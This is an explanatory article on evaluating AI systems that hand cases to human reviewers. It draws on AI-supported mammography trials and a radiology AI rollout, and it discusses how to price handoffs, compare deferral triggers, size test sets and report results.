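*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the results on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. Counting only the cancers found at screening would not show how many had been missed. The figures below come from several reports on the trial, and those on recalls and false positives cover only the first 80,033 women.

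| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the trial | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The detection rates are in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, the interval-cancer rates are in HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), and the recall figures are in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*.

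The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI-supported reading was non-inferior to double reading, meaning not worse by more than a preset margin. AI-supported reading met that standard for interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* makes the stronger claim that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group. With so few cases, the data are compatible with a range from about 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

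The increase in sensitivity is also easy to misread, because sensitivity can rise without a matching fall in interval cancers. It is calculated here as the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of that number and the interval cancers. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but the interval-cancer rate was only 0.21 per 1,000 lower. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Some would probably have been found at that screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have harmed the woman, and finding these is called overdiagnosis. The European expert panel considers overdiagnosis an unlikely explanation because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds would provide a better test, because the AI group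 should have fewer cancers left to find if AI had mainly found them earlier.

The trial's totals include some human reactions that a simulation leaves out. In the laboratory test by Taib and colleagues, readers missed more of the cancers that the AI had overlooked. If Swedish radiologists did the same, the resulting interval cancers are already counted in the 1.55 per 1,000. The trial can't show how many of these cancers there were, or how much of the extra detection came from the marks rather than the triage. Separating those effects would take four groups: one with marks only, one with triage only, one with both and one with neither.

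MASAI measured readings, recalls, false positives and missed cancers, but a count of readings doesn't measure hours or money. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, said in remarks quoted by Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* that cost-effectiveness still needed study. A hospital would have to subtract the price of the software and the cost of extra follow-up tests from the value of any radiologist time saved.

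That time may be worth less than one would expect from a 44% reduction. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* found that reading all 247,122 screening exams in Norway in 2024 took 6.5 working years, shared among 95 radiologists at 16 centres. Screen-reading took up about 9% of their available working days. If Norway achieved the same reduction as MASAI and every reading took equally long, it would save about 2.9 working years, or roughly five days a year for each radiologist. Those days are useful where radiologists are scarce, but they would not allow any centre to employ one fewer person.

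*Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto) describes a more recent prospective study, published in March 2026, that tested a pathway closer to full deferral. Radiologists did not read the two-thirds of exams that the AI classified as low-risk. Detection rose by 15%, but recalls also rose by nearly 15%. The share of recalled women who had cancer stayed about the same, so the extra recalls found cancer about as often as the others. Whether they are worthwhile depends on how a programme weighs earlier diagnosis against more false alarms and follow-up appointments.

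### What a panel does with the AI's flags

The ScreenTrustCAD study, at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm, shows what can happen after a system hands over a case. Two radiologists and an AI system independently assessed mammograms from 54,991 women. If any of the three flagged an exam, radiologists held a consensus discussion, where they reviewed the images, the AI's findings and the woman's medical history and decided whether to recall her.

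*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, examined how these decisions depended on who had flagged the exam. The first two columns of figures come from AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, and the last column is their product.

| Who flagged the exam | Recalled | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 100 exams discussed (calculated) |
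|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0 |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 9.7 |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 28.2 |

The panels recalled women flagged only by the AI a third as often as women flagged only by one radiologist, yet found about twice as many cancers per discussion in the AI-only group. The panels may have trusted the AI too little, though they had good reason for caution because two radiologists had already cleared every exam that only the AI flagged. A high cancer rate among the few women recalled may also show that the panels were good at picking out the most suspicious exams.

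For every 100 exams flagged only by the AI, the panels recalled about five women and found one cancer. The results don't show how many of the other women had cancer. If one of them did, the panels missed half the cancers in this group. The investigators planned to check this with interval cancers once enough time had passed.

The type of cancer also matters. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that 13% of the women recalled after an AI-only flag had invasive cancer, compared with 3.07% after a flag from one radiologist. The AI's advantage remains large, but roughly four in ten of the cancers from its flags were not invasive, and some of those might never have become so.

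The study also counted the work the AI would create. Replacing one of the two radiologists with the AI would save 100,000 readings per 100,000 women but add 1,562 consensus discussions, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2023). If each discussion occupies two radiologists for five times as long as a reading, the extra discussions take as much radiologist time as about 15,600 readings, leaving a net saving of about 84,400. Recalls would fall by 4% even though more exams would go to discussion, because the panels dismissed most of the AI's flags.

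### How reliance changes after launch

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) follows the rollout of an AI system that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot blocking an artery in the lungs. The study covers 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists read at eight sites of an American hospital system between 2012 and 2024. The sites introduced the AI between August 2019 and July 2022. When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and highlights the suspicious area. The rollout shows how people's response to an AI's output can change, although this was not a deferral system, because radiologists still read every scan.

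Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. When the AI found no clot, they disagreed in only 2–3% of cases throughout. Individual radiologists differed widely. Among those most inclined to reject positive findings, the rate fell from about 65% to 30% by the second year, then rose to about 50% by the fifth.

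Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or may have become too trusting. The rejection rate alone can't distinguish the two. Radiologists who reject 12 of every 100 positive findings may be catching every false alarm if there are only 12, but must be accepting at least 13 if there are 25. To find out, the hospitals would need independent experts to review a sample of scans from the first year and another from later years.

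Measuring these radiologists only at launch would have overestimated how often they would later overrule the AI. A long trial can hide the same change by averaging over it. MASAI recruited women for 20 months, so its results may combine radiologists' early caution with greater trust later. Reporting results separately for each stage of recruitment would help reveal such a change, although each stage would include fewer cancers.

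The rollout also shows how hard it is to judge a whole system without randomisation. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues report that scan volume rose by 16% while diagnostic speed and mortality stayed roughly the same, and suggest that the AI improved workflow without harming patients. The 16% is based on 54,150 scans over about seven years and 62,915 over two to five years, so monthly volume grew by much more than 16%. The average radiologist's monthly total nearly doubled, from 5.3 scans to 10.4, but the team acknowledges that staffing changes and the general growth in scanning could explain this.

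Moving urgent scans up the queue showed little sign of saving time. For patients with a clot, the average time from ordering the scan to diagnosis rose by about 23 minutes, from 3.23 to 3.61 hours. The alerts usually came too late to change the order of work, and for the typical radiologist, 99.7% of them arrived after the scan was already open.

Mortality within 30 days rose from 4.34% to 5.13%. The increase of 0.79 percentage points is more than five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be chance. Mortality within a year rose only slightly, from 11.71% to 11.84%. The increase at 30 days doesn't show that the AI harmed anyone, because the patients also changed. The share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%, and the later period included the Covid-19 pandemic. The team plans to use the different start dates at each site to estimate the AI's own effect.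 Until then, the figures can't establish whether radiologists' heavier workload was safe for patients.

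## How should a trigger be compared with its alternatives?

MASAI compared one new pathway with one existing pathway. A hospital or platform choosing a trigger has more options, including a simpler trigger or no trigger, and can compare many of them on the same test cases before running a trial.

### Five comparisons

In the 1,000-case example, the trigger hands over 200 cases and leaves 82 errors. Each alternative below helps to explain that figure.

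| Alternative | Errors | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 100 | Whether handing over helps at all |
| People alone | 80 | How much accuracy the system gives up to save 800 reviews |
| Random deferral of 200 cases | 96 | Whether the trigger picks the right cases |
| Confidence threshold that defers 200 cases | Has to be measured | Whether a learned trigger beats a simple one |
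| Perfect trigger | 20 to 50 | How much a better trigger could still gain |

With random deferral, the model makes 80 errors on the 800 cases it keeps and people make 16 on the other 200, for a total of 96, four fewer than the model makes alone. The trigger removes 18 errors compared with the model alone, so 14 of those come from choosing the cases well.

A perfect trigger hands over a case only when the model is wrong and the person is right, so it leaves only the errors that both would make. In the earlier breakdown, both were wrong on 20 of the 200 deferred cases. On the 800 kept cases, the model makes 32 errors and people make 30, so they could share anywhere from 0 to 30 errors. To narrow that range, people would have to review some of the kept cases.

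A trigger can do worse than random deferral. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), a small model got 92.7% of 1,218 prompts right and the fallback, a larger model, got 87.5%. Deferring the half of the prompts on which the small model was least confident gave 87.7% accuracy. Deferring a random half would have given about 90.1%, the midpoint of the two models' accuracies. Apparently, the fallback was much worse than the small model on the prompts that the confidence threshold selected.

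*System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) used a small, fast model to choose commands in the video game Doom and handed its least confident choices to a slower model that reasons step by step. On 600 test questions, the fast model was right 56% of the time and the slow one 69%. Handing over the least confident 30% raised accuracy to 75%, while handing over the same share at random gave 60%. Two other fast models were slightly more accurate on their own, but deferring their least confident choices was no better than deferring at random, because their confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

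Bailo gives 76% as the upper bound at that deferral rate. The trigger looks almost perfect by comparison only because the bound assumes a selector that identifies the fast model's mistakes but not which of them the slow model would correct. The published figures imply that the slow model would correct about two-thirds of them. A trigger that could identify those could reach about 85% with the same number of handoffs.

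A confidence threshold needs no extra training, so a learned trigger should have to beat it. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025), one learned trigger mostly handed over positive images, regardless of how well the model did on them. Other simple rules can be hard to beat. *Routing Beyond Task Categories* (2026) tested a learned trigger that passed questions from a cheap language model to a more expensive one, and compared it with a rule that escalated a random 9% of the questions the cheap model had failed to answer. The learned trigger scored 0.95 percentage points higher on 144 questions, but the 95% interval ran from −0.45 to 2.95, so the test doesn't establish that learning helped.

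The model alone should also be improved with simple adjustments before the comparison. If a missed fraud costs more than a false alarm, a bank can lower the score at which the model raises an alarm, without any handoffs. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) therefore calculates how cheap human review must be to beat a model already tuned this way.

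### Comparing triggers when the price is uncertain

Suppose the model alone makes 100 errors per 1,000 cases. Trigger A hands over 100 cases and leaves 88 errors, while trigger B hands over 300 and leaves 76. If h is the price of a handoff, measured in errors, then

**total cost = errors left + h × number of handoffs.**

| Price of a handoff (h) | Model alone | Trigger A | Trigger B |
|---|---|---|---|
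| 0 | 100 | 88 | 76 |
| 0.03 | 100 | 91 | 85 |
| 0.06 | 100 | 94 | 94 |
| 0.09 | 100 | 97 | 103 |
| 0.12 | 100 | 100 | 112 |

A's 100 handoffs remove 12 errors, or 0.12 per handoff. B makes 200 more handoffs and removes another 12 errors, or 0.06 per extra handoff. B is therefore cheapest when the price of a handoff, measured in errors, is below 0.06. A is cheapest between 0.06 and 0.12, and the model alone is cheapest above 0.12. An evaluator who compared B only with the model alone would find a break-even price of 0.08 and choose B at 0.07, even though A is cheaper at that price.

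*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that returns diminish in this way when a trigger hands over the cases with the largest expected savings first.

A cost curve of the table has h on the horizontal axis and total cost on the vertical axis. The model alone is a flat line at 100. A's line starts at 88 and rises by one for each 0.01 increase in h, and B's starts at 76 and rises by three. At any h, the best choice is the one with the lowest line. The lowest stretches of the three lines form the lower envelope, which follows B up to 0.06, then A up to 0.12, then the flat line.

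*Cost Curves* (Drummond and Holte, 2005) describes this method for ordinary two-class classifiers. The horizontal axis represents how common positive cases are and how much each kind of error costs, but not the cost of handing over. On a set of Japanese credit applications, a one-rule classifier made fewer errors than a decision tree when more than 44.5% of cases were positive and more errors below that, a reversal that a single average score would hide. Applying cost curves to classifiers that abstain is not a new idea, as the University of Alberta's *Papers Describing Cost Curves* lists a 2006 workshop paper on the subject by Caroline Friedel.

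The ranking of real triggers can also change with the amount reviewers can check. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) compares rules for deferring uncertain parts of an image to a reviewer. One rule removed the most errors when reviewers could check 5–10% of the material, and another removed the most at 20–30%, though the two were almost tied at 20% (60.7% and 61.3%).

If one trigger leaves fewer errors than another and also hands over fewer cases, its total cost is lower however much a handoff costs. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015) identifies further situations in which one system is better whatever the costs, provided that handing over a case never costs more than getting it wrong.

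The lines are straight only if every handoff costs the same. Researchers usually assume this, as *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* notes, although real costs may vary. If B's 300 handoffs create a queue and A's 100 do not, the evaluator should use a higher cost per handoff for B.

### Estimating the price of a handoff

An evaluator can add up the costs of a handoff in money and convert the total into errors:

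**h = (labour + delay + added risk) ÷ cost of an error.**

Suppose reviewers cost $36 an hour and are busy half the time. A five-minute review then costs $6, including idle time. If the case waits ten minutes and each hour of delay costs $6, the delay adds $1. If an error costs $100, the price of deferral is $7, or 0.07 of the cost of an error, before any added risk, so A is the best choice. If the employer has to pay for a full shift however many cases arrive, the wages should raise the starting point of the trigger's line instead of its slope.

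Added risk is harder to put a dollar figure on. A team may know that interruptions cause mistakes in reviewers' other work without knowing how many. It can still calculate how much that risk would have to cost to change the decision. In this example, A remains the best choice until the added risk reaches $5 per handoff. B is already too expensive, and any added risk would increase its cost.

The cost of an error should be treated the same way. With a handoff at $7, A is best if an error costs between about $58 and $117. Below that range, the model should work alone, and above it, B is worth its extra handoffs. Reporting this range is more useful than reporting only the best option at $100, because readers with different error costs can see which option suits them.

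### When one error outweighs thousands of handoffs

An average cost per error can hide a rare disaster. Suppose one case in 100,000 leads to an error costing $2 million, while ordinary errors still cost $100. At $7 per handoff, preventing one such disaster would pay for about 286,000 handoffs, so a trigger that looks wasteful on ordinary errors could be well worth its cost.

A test of 1,000 cases would have a 99% chance of containing no such disaster, so it would provide almost no evidence about this benefit. Developers could build test cases that resemble the disaster, then check whether the trigger fires and whether the fallback prevents the harm. Both checks are necessary because a large possible loss doesn't justify a trigger that misses the dangerous cases, or one that hands them to a driver with too little time to react. The handoff might also cause disasters of its own, which the evaluator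 should subtract from the benefit.

It is best to report rare, severe errors separately from the ordinary total. Otherwise, a single such error, or its absence, could decide which trigger appears better.

### How many deferred cases are enough?

The precision of the estimated effect of deferral depends on the number of deferred cases, which may be a small part of the test set. In the 1,000-case example, with 200 deferred cases, the estimated effect of nine percentage points has a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 17.6. The handoffs could barely help, or they could help about twice as much as estimated.

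If both the model and the person decide every deferred case, the number needed is roughly

**deferred cases needed = 7.85 × (d − δ²) ÷ δ²,**

where δ is the difference to detect and d is the share of deferred cases on which exactly one of them is right. The figure 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. In the example, people corrected 48 errors and introduced 30, so d is 78 ÷ 200 = 0.39. With δ at 0.09, the evaluator needs about 370 deferred cases. A system that defers 20% of its cases would need a test set of about 1,850, and one that defers 2% would need 18,500. With only 200 deferred cases, the chance of detecting the difference is little better than even.

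If the model and the person can't both decide the same cases, the evaluator could assign each deferred case to one of them at random. That would take about 800 cases, 400 for each.

Showing that a handoff is worth its price takes more data than showing that it helps. If the price is 0.05, the nine-point effect exceeds it by only four points, and detecting that margin takes about 1,870 deferred cases.

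These calculations assume that the cases are independent. Ten images of one patient provide less information than one image from each of ten patients, because whatever confuses the model or the doctor in one image may confuse them in the others. With m cases per patient and a correlation of r between results from the same patient, the required number of cases rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × r. If m is 10 and r is 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so the evaluator needs about 1,040 images from 104 patients instead of 370 independent ones. The same problem arises with repeated takeovers by one driver or many moments from one drive. Bailo's 600 questions came from 42 games, so he calculated his intervals by resampling whole games.

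Results from one reviewer also can't show how other reviewers would do, however many cases that person reads.

Evaluators should fix the threshold and the deferral rate before they see the test results. Bailo first chose the fast model and the 30% rate on the same questions he used to measure the gain. He then repeatedly split the games in half, chose on one half and measured on the other. The gain over random deferral fell only from 15 points to 13, which is good evidence that the trigger chose cases well. The advantage over the better of the two models working alone was five points, with an interval from −12 to 11, so there isn't good evidence that the combination beat the slow model.

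Choosing settings on separate cases leaves fewer labelled cases for testing. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) set aside 700 expert-labelled cases for this purpose, after finding that larger sets brought little improvement. A team with only 500 labelled cases might do better to fix a simple threshold in advance and use all 500 for testing.

### What reporting standards leave out

Medical researchers already have checklists that cover part of this. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) presents one. Its items cover whether researchers set thresholds in advance, how they chose the sample size, how precise the estimates are and how they handled indeterminate results. A study could satisfy the item on indeterminate results by stating that it excluded every case the AI would have handed over. The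 checklist has no item for the fallback's accuracy on those cases, a comparison with random deferral or the cost of a handover.

*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* presents CONSORT-AI, a checklist for randomised trials that adds 14 items to the general CONSORT checklist of 2010. Researchers have to explain how the AI's output contributed to decisions, and either analyse its performance errors or justify not doing so. They don't have to report separate outcomes for the patients whom the AI handed over, or the staff time those patients required. *CONSORT 2025 statement* has since updated the general checklist, which now has 30 items.

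Elvidge, Hawksworth and colleagues (2024) provide a separate standard for costs in *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards for Interventions That Use Artificial Intelligence*. It lists 38 items for economic evaluations, including whether the AI dictates a decision or leaves it to the user. When they tried the checklist on nine published evaluations, none adequately reported five of the AI-specific items. *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* found that none of 18 studies of AI eye screening mentioned an AI-specific checklist, though most of them appeared before this one existed.

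### A minimum for early research

Researchers can reasonably object that full accounting is too demanding for early work. Someone testing a new training loss on CIFAR-10 has no reviewers, queue or wages to measure, and requiring a clinical trial would stop useful research. Longer checklists also discourage people from using them. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* lists the length of STARD-AI as a possible barrier.

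But much of the missing information costs little or nothing to report. A minimal report could contain:

- the number of kept and deferred cases, at a threshold fixed before testing;
- the model's errors on each group;
- the fallback's errors on the deferred cases, and whether they come from real people, a simulation or an assumption;
- the results of random deferral and a confidence threshold at the same deferral rate;
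- the break-even price of a handoff, with an interval.

Researchers can calculate the break-even price, which is the number of errors removed per handoff, without knowing anyone's wages. A hospital can then compare that price with its own costs.

If there is no fallback yet, researchers can report how accurate one would have to be. In the 1,000-case example, the model would have been right on 66% of the deferred cases, so with a penalty of 0.05 per deferral, a fallback would need to get more than 71% of them right.
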